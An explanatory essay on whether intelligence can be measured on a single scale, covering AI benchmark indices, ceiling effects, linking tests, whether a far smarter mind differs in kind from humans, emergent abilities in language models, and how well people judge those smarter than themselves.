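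People can expect AI systems to become far smarter than humans without believing that intelligence is a single quantity. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No", but points out that humans far outdo chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either. A similar gap could open between AI systems and humans, whether or not anybody can express it as a number.

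Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) make the same reply as a joke in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*. Their paper, dated 1 April, gives seven arguments that no machine can ever be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless, since it could refer to height, weight, volume or "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height". They say any machine will surely be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others, and allow that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

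The parody shows that Kelly's conclusion doesn't follow merely from there being many measures. A cargo ship is larger than a person in height, weight and volume, so it is larger however the three are weighted. "Larger" would become meaningless only if the measures ranked the things being compared differently. But the parody doesn't show that measures of intelligence agree as measures of size do. Geometry ensures that anything that grows without changing shape gains height, weight and volume together. No such law guarantees that a mind that improves at mathematics will also get better at reading faces.

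Calling a machine "smarter than humans" has a clear meaning if the speaker says which problems count and the machine comes out ahead under every reasonable weighting of them. This ranks the machine above humans but doesn't measure the gap. Similarly, even if humans did better than chimpanzees on every problem on the list, that wouldn't show how much smarter humans are.

The available evidence suggests that AI models that are better at one kind of task tend to be better at others. The research organisation Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* cautions that comparing models from very different years raises the correlations, since a model usually beats one that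 is several years older at almost everything. Newer models have also tended to use more computing power and data. A developer with a fixed budget might still have to give up some of one ability to get more of another, so these figures don't refute Tooby.

### One number for many benchmarks

Epoch AI cites this agreement between benchmarks as a reason for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number for general capability. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the index combines results from 41 benchmarks, even though no model has taken all of them. The method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), assumes that each model has one capability and each benchmark one difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which is the Rasch formula with an added slope:

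expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A benchmark's slope measures how sharply it separates models near its level of difficulty. WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles) both have an estimated difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 index points to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

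Epoch AI's software looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. New results can therefore change a model's number even if nobody has retested it, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. The unit and the zero are conventions, which Epoch AI chose so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 has 150. In an earlier version, GPT-5 had 2.7. As with IQ scores, it therefore makes no sense to call one model 15 percent more capable than another.

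Epoch AI says that a 10-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that these equal steps come from the S-shaped curve in the index's formula. If the slope is 1, raising a score from 27 to 50 percent counts as one unit of capability, and raising it from 50 to 88 percent counts as two. Other curves can fit the scores as well, with different spacing between models. If each benchmark may have its own curve, the scores determine only the order of the models. That order accounts for most of what the index shows, since plain ranks correlate with the index values at about 0.97.

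How a scale spaces its units affects how fast progress appears. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 index points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon when the index came out. If models gained 5 points every six months, a graph of the index would be a straight line, while a graph of time horizons would rise ever more steeply. Neither graph shows how fast intelligence itself is growing unless there is a reason to prefer its units.

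A single number also hides differences between models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the weighted mixtures of benchmarks that explain the most variation between models. The best mixture gives positive weight to its main benchmarks and explains about half the variation. The second is only just distinguishable from chance. Models score high on it if they do well at multi-step computer use but worse at vision and very hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude. Two models with the same overall score can be good at noticeably different things.

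Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the large common part of benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark scores. Psychologists have a similar problem explaining the general factor, since children's scores would also correlate if separate abilities helped each other grow. Epoch AI treats "Claudiness" as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on computer tasks doesn't seem to have made its models exceptional at mathematics.

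A single scale works even less well when people are added to it. Most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI's puzzles and little better than chance on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, while many AI models show the reverse. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) notes that no single index can rank people above these models on one test and below them on the other, and uses four abilities instead. In its results, which predate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best models scored above every group of humans in scientific knowledge but below human experts at abstract puzzles. These results are uncertain, because only 6 percent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and without extra assumptions the fitting procedure found different sets of abilities on different runs. Even with those assumptions, four runs out of ten placed the human groups differently.

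The same model can have two scores on the same benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 3 September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7 percent in the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9 percent in a set-up that used OpenAI's own features for managing which information stays available to the model as it works. The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other companies' models. The higher score is a better guide to what Astra can do with software made for it. People's abilities depend on their tools too. A person with a map and a pencil can keep track of several thousand acorns, so whether squirrels are better than people at this depends on whether people are allowed to use tools.

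### When the gap is too wide for the test

A kitchen scale that goes up to 5 kg gives the same reading for a child and a horse, and it may not register a feather. Tests have the same limits. A test has a ceiling effect when many of the people or programs taking it get nearly everything right, and a floor effect when many get nearly everything wrong. The AI test ARC-AGI-3 went from a floor effect to a ceiling effect in six months. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that no leading AI model scored above 1 percent when the foundation released the test in March 2026. A model has since scored 99.9 percent, which leaves hardly any room to rank a better one.

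In the Rasch model, the information that a test question, or item, gives about someone's ability is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a right answer. It is largest when p is one half, because a tester learns less from an answer that is easier to predict. The table shows how many items a tester needs to estimate ability with a standard error (the typical size of a mistake) of half a unit.

| Gap between ability and difficulty | Chance of a right answer | Information per item | Items needed |
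|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.045 | 89 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 602 |

When ability and difficulty differ by 3 units, the tester needs about 5.5 times as many items as when they match. When they differ by 5 units, the tester needs about 38 times as many. These numbers are the same whether the items are too hard or too easy.

Real tests do worse than the table suggests. At a gap of 5 units, the model predicts only about four wrong answers in 602. A very able person who misreads one question in a hundred would make about six more, so the test would mostly measure how carefully she reads. A single error in the answer key would also matter. Guessing distorts scores at the low end, since someone who knows nothing will still get about a quarter of the questions right on a test with four options per question.

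*A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off test makers face in choosing where a test is accurate. If all the questions have about the same difficulty, the test is accurate for abilities near that level and nearly useless elsewhere. If the difficulties vary widely, the test covers a wide range but has few questions at each level, so the results are noisy. The only way to improve both range and precision is to add questions. Epoch AI handles these limits by including a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent.

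Competitions run into the same trouble. Chess players have Elo ratings, which go up with wins and down with losses. The difference between two ratings gives the stronger player's expected score, counting a draw as half a point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

A lead of 400 Elo points gives an expected score of 0.91 per game, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. This is the Rasch curve, with about 174 Elo points to one Rasch unit. In a match of a hundred games, the weaker player can expect to score about nine points if the rating gap is 400, one point if it is 800, and a tenth of a point if it is 1,200. A hundred games would therefore do little to distinguish a gap of 800 from one of 1,200.

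Unlike IQ scores, Elo ratings can be converted into strengths whose ratios mean something. As *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains, a player with twice the strength has twice the odds of winning against any given opponent. But these ratios compare only odds of winning. The best chess programs never lose to a human, yet few people would conclude that they are infinitely better at chess. Avoiding clear mistakes is almost enough to explain their record. Chess also has a ceiling, since perfect play can't be improved. Strong programs draw with each other so often from the normal starting position that organisers begin their games from positions that favour one side.

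Very high IQs raise a different version of the problem, because an IQ score is a rank among people. On the bell curve, only about one person in 31,600 has an IQ above 160. Testers usually set their norms with a few thousand people. A sample of 3,000 would contain about 68 people above 130 and about four above 145, but would have less than a one in ten chance of including anyone above 160. The group for any one age is smaller still. A reported IQ of 175 therefore depends on a formula that extends the curve beyond the people tested. An IQ of 200 would mean ranking first among about 76 billion people, some nine times as many as are alive.

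METR's time horizons for AI models have reached a similar limit. METR plots how often a model succeeds at tasks against the time skilled people need for them, fits a curve, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If a model completes nearly every task, that length is near or beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate depends on a few results. With only five tasks longer than 16 hours, for example, one extra success would raise the model's success rate on them by 20 percentage points. METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", which is compatible with a true figure of 20 hours or 60. Longer tasks would help, but METR needs to know how long each one takes a skilled person, and a 40-hour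 task takes a working week.

### Joining tests together

Testers can cover a wide range by using several overlapping tests, as physicists do with thermometers. Mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so below that physicists use other thermometers, which they first compare with mercury ones at temperatures where both work.

Suppose a group of pupils has an average ability 2 units above the difficulty of an easy test and 1 unit below that of a hard test. The hard test is then 3 units harder than the easy one. If some university students are 2 units above the hard test, they are 5 units above the easy test, though none has taken it. Easier and harder tests can extend the scale in both directions. The Epoch index puts early and current language models on the same scale in this way, even where no single benchmark could usefully test both.

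The calculation assumes that both tests depend on the same ability. If the easy test is mostly arithmetic and the hard one mostly algebra, the 3 units mix a difference in difficulty with a difference in subject. The calculation also assumes that the curve relating ability to success has the same shape on both tests. Otherwise, a unit on one may not equal a unit on the other. Errors also accumulate from link to link. If each link has a random error of about 0.2 units, the total error after 25 links will typically be about 1 unit, but if every error is 0.2 units in the same direction, the total will be 5.

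AI benchmarks could well produce an error in the same direction at every link, because people design each one to separate the models available at the time. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that progress in AI could be slowing while each new benchmark covers a narrower range of ability than the last. If researchers misjudged those ranges, the index might still rise steadily. They can tell this slowdown from steady progress only by assuming that all benchmarks have curves of the same shape.

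If a chain of tests puts two test-takers on the same scale, the distance between them should be the same whichever tests connect them. For people and AI models it often isn't. A comparison using ARC-AGI ranks ordinary people above many models, but one using GPQA ranks those same models above ordinary people. Adding more questions wouldn't fix this, because the two comparisons put people and models in opposite orders.

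Links between animals and people are hard to find. A test that connects mice with people must be one that both can take and sometimes fail, and animals may fail for reasons unrelated to ability. A longer chain might use mazes to connect mice with monkeys, pattern puzzles to connect monkeys with children, and school questions to connect children with adults. Adjacent links would share test-takers, but each link would test something different. Physicists can combine readings from different thermometers because they have a theory of what all of them measure. Without such a theory for intelligence, we would have no reason to assume that the differences measured at each link add up to a single distance from mouse to adult.

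## Is a much higher intelligence different in kind?

No chain of tests reaches from mice to adult humans, and one possible reason is that new abilities, such as language, appear along the way. If so, more new abilities could appear beyond the human level. Some people expect a mind much smarter than a human to be like a human mind with more speed and memory. Others expect it to have thoughts that no human could follow, however long the explanation.

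### Three ways to outdo a human mind

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three ways a mind could far exceed ours. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, summarizes them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, as in a company, and is best at tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, even if it is no better or faster at the things humans can do. Bostrom explains quality by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a particular mental capability with people who lack it.

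Speed alone would make a mind seem very strange. In a passage quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), Bostrom imagines someone whose mind runs 10,000 times faster than ours watching a friend drop a teacup. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would seem to last an hour and a quarter (Bostrom says several hours), long enough to read a scientific paper. A mind a million times faster than ours could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. But a person who lived for a thousand years could presumably do the same work, so it need not be beyond human understanding.

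Quality is harder to define. *Superintelligence 5* compares ways of being better at finding a fact on the internet. Someone who worked ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching together would be only a little faster than one. But it isn't clear what ten times the quality would mean. If Michell is right that the steps in an ability can differ in kind, there may be no such multiple.

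Bostrom also distinguishes what a mind can do directly from what it can do by first building something else. Given a thousand years, a fast mind could design a mind of higher quality, so he thinks all three kinds of mind could eventually do the same tasks. But a mind can build a better one without understanding what the better one does, just as a village teacher can help to raise a mathematician without ever following one of her proofs.

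### Minds with a ceiling

The usual argument for a difference in quality starts with chimpanzees. Wait But Why's *Is there a ceiling on what our brains can understand?* points out that a chimpanzee looking at a skyscraper can't build one and doesn't even realise that people did. The blogger is sure that even if a group of chimpanzees lived for a million years and spent all of it with the best human teachers, they would never learn enough quantum mechanics to build a particle accelerator. Since humans and chimpanzees are similar species, he thinks that humans probably also have a limit on what they can understand, and that a mind a few steps above ours could not explain its work to us.

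The comparison makes a human ceiling plausible, but it doesn't rule out a threshold between chimpanzees and humans beyond which there are no more ceilings. Two similar things can lie on opposite sides of a threshold, as water at 99 °C and water at 101 °C lie on opposite sides of the boiling point.

Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* is a work of fiction consisting largely of lectures by Golem, a military supercomputer that has lost interest in war and taken up philosophy. According to Golem, intelligence comes in separate zones with gaps between them. A mind can improve steadily within its zone, but to reach the next one it must rebuild itself without knowing what it will become. Golem has to simplify its thoughts to talk to people, and a more advanced machine, Honest Annie, doesn't talk to them at all. Lem's zones are a good illustration of a heterogeneous order, whose steps differ in kind, though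 fiction isn't evidence that intelligence is ordered this way.

Philosophers have argued for limits on what a mind can understand on more specific grounds. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn calls a kind of mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't let it grasp that property. His main example is whatever property of the brain makes it conscious. A person can find her pain by looking inward, but she can't observe her brain cells that way. A surgeon who examines her brain finds only cells, and theories built to explain what he sees will just add more physical properties of the same sort. McGinn concludes that people can't grasp the link between the brain and consciousness, although a differently built mind might find it quite simple.

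The linguist Noam Chomsky divides questions into problems, on which human minds can make progress, and mysteries, on which they can't. He compares us with rats, which can learn complicated mazes but can't learn one whose solution depends on prime numbers. Chomsky thinks such limits come with the abilities themselves. A child learns a language from a few years of patchy examples because her mind is prepared for languages of a certain form. The same preparation makes languages of other forms hard or impossible for her to learn in that way. Chomsky expects our ability to form scientific theories to have limits for the same reason.

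People cannot easily tell which questions are mysteries to the human mind. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte said that people would never learn what the stars are made of. Within thirty years, scientists were identifying chemical elements in stars by splitting starlight into its colours. A question can seem unanswerable because nobody has yet thought of the right instrument, so the long failure to explain consciousness is only weak evidence for McGinn's conclusion. Even if he is right, his argument concerns one property, and a mind that could not understand that property might still understand everything else.

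### Degree and kind in animals

The gap between an average person and Einstein may be a poor guide to the gap between people and a mind that works differently. Yudkowsky (2002) gives a genetic reason in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. Evolution builds a complicated organ gradually, and a new part that depends on earlier parts can spread only if most of the population already has them. If an eye needed five genes and each person had a 20 percent chance of carrying each one, only one person in 3,125 would have a complete eye. People therefore share almost all of their mental machinery and differ mainly through small variations in it, whereas a human and an amoeba differ in the machinery itself.

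Species differ more, and the dispute about them goes back to Charles Darwin, who wrote in *Descent of Man* (1871) that the mental faculties of humans and lower animals "do not differ in kind, although immensely in degree". Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argue in *Darwin's mistake* (2008) that he was wrong. They accept that evolution is gradual, but think it has left a deep break between human minds and all others. Many animals learn relations they can see, such as which of two objects is larger, but in Penn and colleagues' view, only humans reason systematically about relations between relations. For example, preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse.

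Researchers have used a matching task to look for this ability in animals. An animal sees a pair of identical objects, AA, and then has to choose BB, which is also an identical pair, over CD. Some apes have passed this test with pairs, and baboons and pigeons have passed versions with larger sets of objects. Penn and colleagues object that an animal could pass without any idea of sameness, by estimating how varied the first display looks and picking the option that looks about as varied.

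A 2001 experiment by Joël Fagot and colleagues supports the objection. They showed two baboons and two people displays of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different. Both species learned to choose the matching display. When the researchers cut the number of icons in the first display from 16 to two, the people did about as well as before. The baboons still did well when the two icons were alike, but fell to chance when the icons were different.

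Penn and colleagues use entropy as their measure of variety. When all the icons in a display are different, its entropy is the base-2 logarithm of the number of icons, so sixteen different icons have an entropy of 4 bits and two have 1 bit. Identical icons have an entropy of 0, however many there are. Cutting the display to two icons therefore brought the entropy of "different" displays much closer to that of "same" displays, which stayed at 0. That would explain why the baboons failed only on "different" displays. Two baboons are a tiny sample, but Edward Wasserman, one of Fagot's co-authors, and his colleagues found in separate experiments that pigeons and baboons also did better at judging whether items were the same or different when there were 16 items rather than two.

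Most of the replies published with *Darwin's mistake* disagreed with it, as Bownds (2008) notes in *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?*. Some cited flexible reasoning about relations in dolphins and birds. Others questioned where the human advantage comes from. Of five chimpanzees given the task with pairs, the four who had earlier been trained with symbols passed and the fifth failed. Three-year-old children choose at random on this task, but do far better if the experimenter uses a word such as "double" for a matching pair. In *Taking symbols for granted?*, Lupyan (2008) accepts that animals don't handle such relations the way humans do, but asks whether external symbols, such as words, produce the difference. If they do, much of the gap comes from what humans learn from each other, and a human who grew up without language might handle these relations the way animals do.

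*Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) suggests instead that the gap looks so sharp because all our closest relatives have died out. If we could test Neanderthals and *Homo erectus*, we might find a smooth series connecting chimpanzees to humans. Extinction would explain the missing intermediates, but nobody can check how these species would have done on the matching task.

The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. Penn and colleagues describe the break as a difference in how closely minds approximate a physical symbol system, which they treat as a matter of degree, but they hold that some of the abilities this difference leads to are found only in humans. A physical symbol system combines symbols according to the roles they play. For example, "Ann chased Ben" and "Ben chased Ann" contain the same symbols with the roles reversed.

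Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, use the same pattern to defend Darwin. They argue that humans became unique through a general increase in how much information the brain can process and share among systems such as memory, attention and learning. Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique* contrasts this with "silver bullet" theories, which explain human intelligence by a single new feature, such as tool use. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example of how more capacity could produce something new. To recognise the repeating pattern ABAB, an animal has to remember at least four items. An animal that can hold only three cannot recognise that AB has repeated, so being able to hold one more gives it a new ability.

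So two minds whose machinery differs in degree can differ in kind in what they can do. This makes the chimpanzee comparison more worrying, because extra capacity in a more intelligent mind than ours could also bring new abilities. But humans, unlike other animals, can get around many limits of memory by writing things down.

### What a person can do with pen and paper

Someone with a notebook can keep track of a million letters, so the limit that keeps an animal from recognizing ABAB wouldn't stop her. The physicist David Deutsch believes that people have crossed a threshold beyond which they can understand anything that can be understood, a claim known as universality. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he compares this to the change from Roman numerals, which need new symbols for ever larger numbers, to a system in which ten digits are enough to write any whole number. No later system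 can write more whole numbers than that. On this view, a much smarter mind could be ahead of us only in speed and memory, and we can add to both with machines.

The theory of computation lends some support to the view that a much higher intelligence differs from ours only in degree. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine, modelled on a human clerk doing sums on paper, that reads and writes one symbol at a time. With the right instructions and enough time and paper, such a machine can carry out any procedure that any known computer can. A person can do by hand whatever the machine does, so a patient person could in principle run a superintelligent program. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in a 2008 blog post that if a mind merely thinks ten thousand times faster than ours, we could still understand what it does by playing it back in extreme slow motion.

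A computer that does a billion steps a second would take about 17 minutes to run a program of 10¹² (a trillion) steps. A person following the same program in slow motion, at one step a second without sleep, would need about 31,700 years. More people or better tools can reduce this, but some problems have deadlines. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010) points out that people may need to solve a problem to preserve the conditions that let them solve problems at all. If they can't solve such a problem in time, they will never be able to solve it.

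A person with unlimited time could still carry out steps without understanding them. In the early 1950s Turing played a game of chess by following a program's instructions by hand, taking about half an hour over each move. A clerk who had never heard of chess could have followed the same instructions and produced reasonable moves without knowing why they were good, or even that he was playing a game.

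Deutsch could reply that his claim is about explanations, and that people understand new things by inventing theories, which involves much more than copying symbols. That is a fair description of science, but Turing's result would then no longer support his claim, because the result concerns only which procedures a machine can carry out. An ant's nervous system might also be able to carry out any procedure if somebody could wire and supply it suitably, yet nobody can teach an ant algebra. There is no proof like Turing's about what a mind can learn to understand, which is what matters here.

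It is also unclear who has crossed the threshold. Many people never become comfortable with algebra, let alone quantum mechanics. Poor teaching, lack of interest and lack of time explain some of this, and nobody has tested whether these people could learn the material with a perfect tutor and a thousand years. But if some would still fail, then only some humans are above the threshold, and we would need another argument for believing that nothing is beyond the cleverest people.

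### How much a person can hold in mind

Understanding seems to require keeping several things in mind at once, and people can keep only a few. According to *The Magical Mystery Four*, the central store of working memory holds three to five meaningful items in young adults. What counts as an item depends on what a person knows. The digits 1, 0, 6 and 6 are one item for someone who recognises the year of the Battle of Hastings, and four for someone who doesn't.

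In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), the psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues tested how many variables people can relate to each other. The 30 participants, academic staff and graduate students experienced with this kind of data, looked at bar charts of invented results and chose the description that matched. A chart might show that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that this preference is stronger for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes. This is a two-way interaction, because the effect of freshness depends on the flavour. In a three-way interaction, the difference between flavours also depends on a third variable, such as whether the cakes have icing.

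Halford and colleagues chose interactions because a reader can't easily split them into smaller questions. They also tried to vary only the complexity, for example by comparing a four-way interaction with two three-way interactions that together had the same number of bars and about as much text. Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. The researchers concluded that four variables are about the limit. Participants also lost confidence as the problems became harder (University of Queensland, 2005), so they had some sense that the problems were beyond them. The researchers warned that workers whose tasks are too complex may switch to a simpler version and make the wrong decision.

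The same people could have worked out a five-way interaction if they had a pencil and the height of each bar. If each variable has two values, there are 32 bars. Subtracting them in pairs gives 16 differences, subtracting those in pairs gives eight, and so on until a single number remains after 31 subtractions. A schoolchild could do every step and get the correct answer, but might have no idea how the five variables affect each other. Months of practice might help, since people can learto remember a familiar combination of variables as a single item. The experiment shows how little people can take in at one sitting, but it doesn't test what they could learn over a career.

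In their reply to McGinn, *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry distinguish being unable to get an intuitive feel for something from being unable to represent it at all. Physicists can't picture curved four-dimensional space-time, but they can write equations for it and test them against the motion of planets. Vlerick and Boudry argue that instruments, notation and other people extend what a mind can reach, so human knowledge can go beyond the limits of an unaided brain.

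This is a good reply to arguments that begin with the unaided brain, and the history of physics is strong evidence for it. It works best for subjects that divide into parts. No engineer understands every component of an airliner, but each can understand her own part and rely on a short description of the rest. If the parts depend on one another as closely as the variables in Halford's charts, a short description leaves out what matters, and adding engineers won't help much. Neither Turing's result nor the history of science can show whether a much smarter mind's reasoning would divide into parts small enough for a person to understand.

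There may also be things that we can't even ask about. Wolpert (2022) considers what we could know about things we can't conceive of. He calls language perhaps the most important aid to thought that humans have developed, but emphasises how limited it is. Since people ultimately express mathematics in language, he asks whether mathematics might be deeply limited too. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, can't do geometry or even wonder whether there is something it can't do. We might be in a similar position even with notebooks and computers, because we use them to extend the forms of thought we already have.

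Nobody can give an example of an idea that humans can't conceive, because anyone who understood the example would disprove it. This makes Wolpert's possibility very hard to test. It also weakens a common argument for universality, that nobody can name anything people couldn't grasp with enough time, because we couldn't name such a thing even if it existed.

### When steady improvement looks like a jump

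A mind can also appear to gain a new ability when it has only become a little more reliable. Suppose a task has ten steps and a single mistake ruins it. If each step has the same independent chance of success, the chance of completing the task is that number raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting each step right | Success on a ten-step task | Success on a hundred-step task |
|---|---|---|
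| 80% | 11% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Someone who gets 80 percent of steps right will usually fail a ten-step task, and someone who gets 99 percent right will usually succeed. If an observer sees only finished tasks, the second person seems to have an ability that the first lacks, although both do the same thing at every step. On a hundred-step task, the big improvement in success rate comes later, between 99 and 99.9 percent.

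AI researchers have long argued about this. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. They collected dozens of examples. On a set of arithmetic problems, for instance, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and then their scores rose sharply. Many readers saw this as evidence that simply enlarging a model could suddenly produce something new.

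Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had produced most of the jumps. An answer to a long sum counts as correct only if every digit is right, so the score behaves like the success rate in the table. When they gave partial credit for answers that were nearly right, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks that had supplied many of the examples, more than 92 percent of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring rules that make gradual improvement look sudden. They also made ordinary image-recognition models appear to have emergent abilities by choosing harsh enough scoring rules.

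The way tasks are scored explains many of the jumps, but the jumps still matter. A shopkeeper needs the right total, and one wrong digit can make it useless. Scoring also doesn't seem to explain every jump. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring rules gave credit for gradual improvement.

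A 2025 study by Rosie Zhao and colleagues complicates both accounts. They trained many small models that were identical except for random choices made during training. On some tasks, the models either mostly succeeded or mostly failed, with few in between. Making the models larger gradually raised the share that succeeded. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump by luck, even though the odds of success changed smoothly. But the successful models did differ from the failures, and changing the scoring rule wouldn't remove that difference.

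The arithmetic in the table also assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't make the next one more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), by Sinha, Arun and colleagues, tested this by giving language models a long but simple task, with all the knowledge and instructions they needed. Larger models completed many more steps correctly, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on a single step. Accuracy on each step fell as the task went on, partly because models were more likely to make a mistake when the text they were reading contained their earlier mistakes. Larger models still had this problem, but models that reasoned in writing before each answer largely avoided it. This new way of working changed how errors built up, which a table with a fixed reliability for each row can't represent.

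The same uncertainty applies to the steep rise in the best scores on ARC-AGI-3's games within six months of its release. The newer models may have a way of discovering a game's rules that the older ones lacked, or they may do the same things with fewer mistakes. Researchers could find out by scoring each step of a game separately. If the older models got most steps right but rarely finished, better reliability would be enough to explain the rise. If they almost always failed at one particular step, such as working out what counts as winning, the newer models would have gained an ability the older ones lacked.

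## How well do people judge those smarter than themselves?

People may notice that another mind is more able than their own even if they can't tell whether it has a new ability or only makes fewer mistakes. They make this judgment when they choose a surgeon, hire an engineer or vote. Psychologists have tested how well people do this, but only with people whose abilities differ by ordinary human amounts.

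### Judging strangers from a minute of video

Christoph Heine and colleagues in Germany asked 198 people to watch 50 one-minute videos of strangers and rate each stranger's intelligence on a five-point scale. The strangers did things like read a weather report aloud, describe a recent experience they had enjoyed, or explain the word "symmetry". Strangers and judges had taken the same three intelligence tests, so the researchers could compare each judge's ratings with the strangers' test scores.

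Hedrih (2026) reports in *Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others* that more intelligent people judged strangers' intelligence more accurately. People who were good at reading emotions, or satisfied with their lives, also did better. Empathy, openness and social curiosity made no difference, and women did no better than men. The accurate judges relied mostly on how clearly the strangers spoke and what they said.

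More intelligent judges were only slightly more accurate. RiotIQ's *The good judge of intelligence*, a forum thread about the study, reports a correlation of about 0.21 between a judge's intelligence and accuracy, and no correlation above 0.23. If intelligence and accuracy both follow bell curves, a judge from the more intelligent half of the group has about a 57 percent chance of being in the more accurate half, compared with 50 percent for a judge picked at random.

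Most of the judges were university students, and many studied psychology, so they may have known what to look for. A bigger limitation is that the researchers measured accuracy across all fifty strangers, so a judge could rank the lower forty well and still be unable to tell the top ten apart. A correlation is also unaffected by the overall level of the ratings, so a judge who rated everyone a point too low would seem as accurate as one who got the level right. Intelligence seems to help a little in judging people generally, but this result doesn't show whether people have special trouble judging those smarter than themselves.

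### Better answers that look wrong

A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit in each column from the larger will work out 33 − 17 as 24. He follows his rule carefully and has no reason to doubt the result. If he sees a classmate's answer of 16, he may well conclude that the classmate made a mistake.

Dunning (2011), in *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*, gives this subtraction error as an example of a mistake that feels like knowledge. In arithmetic, grammar and logic, people judge an answer with the same knowledge they would use to produce one. Someone who lacks that knowledge therefore makes more mistakes and also fails to notice them, which Dunning calls a double burden. The argument doesn't apply to every task, since someone who can't cook can still taste that the soup is too salty.

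In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested whether people change how they rate themselves after seeing better answers than their own. Participants took a grammar test and estimated what percentage of their peers they were better than, both on the test and at grammar generally. The researchers then showed the top and bottom quarters of scorers how other people had answered the same test, and asked them to estimate again.

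| Group and what it estimated | Percentage of peers beaten: estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter, test performance | 69.5 | 79.7 |
| Top quarter, grammar ability | 71.6 | 77.2 |
| Bottom quarter, test performance | 60.5 | 65.4 |
| Bottom quarter, grammar ability | 66.8 | 63.2 |

People in the top quarter actually beat 87.5 percent of their peers on average, and people in the bottom quarter beat 12.5 percent. After seeing other people's test papers, the top quarter estimated their own standing more accurately. They had underrated themselves partly because they assumed that others found the questions as easy as they did. The bottom quarter should have lowered their estimates by about 50 points, but neither of the changes in their estimates was large enough to rule out chance, and their average estimate for the test rose.

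Both groups raised their estimates for the test, so some of the top quarter's improvement may have come from a general rise in estimates rather than from insight. The bottom quarter still failed to lower their estimates after seeing the evidence. Brian Hodges and colleagues found the same difference in 2001 among medical students who watched videos of other students interviewing. The best students raised their ratings of themselves, while the worst left theirs unchanged.

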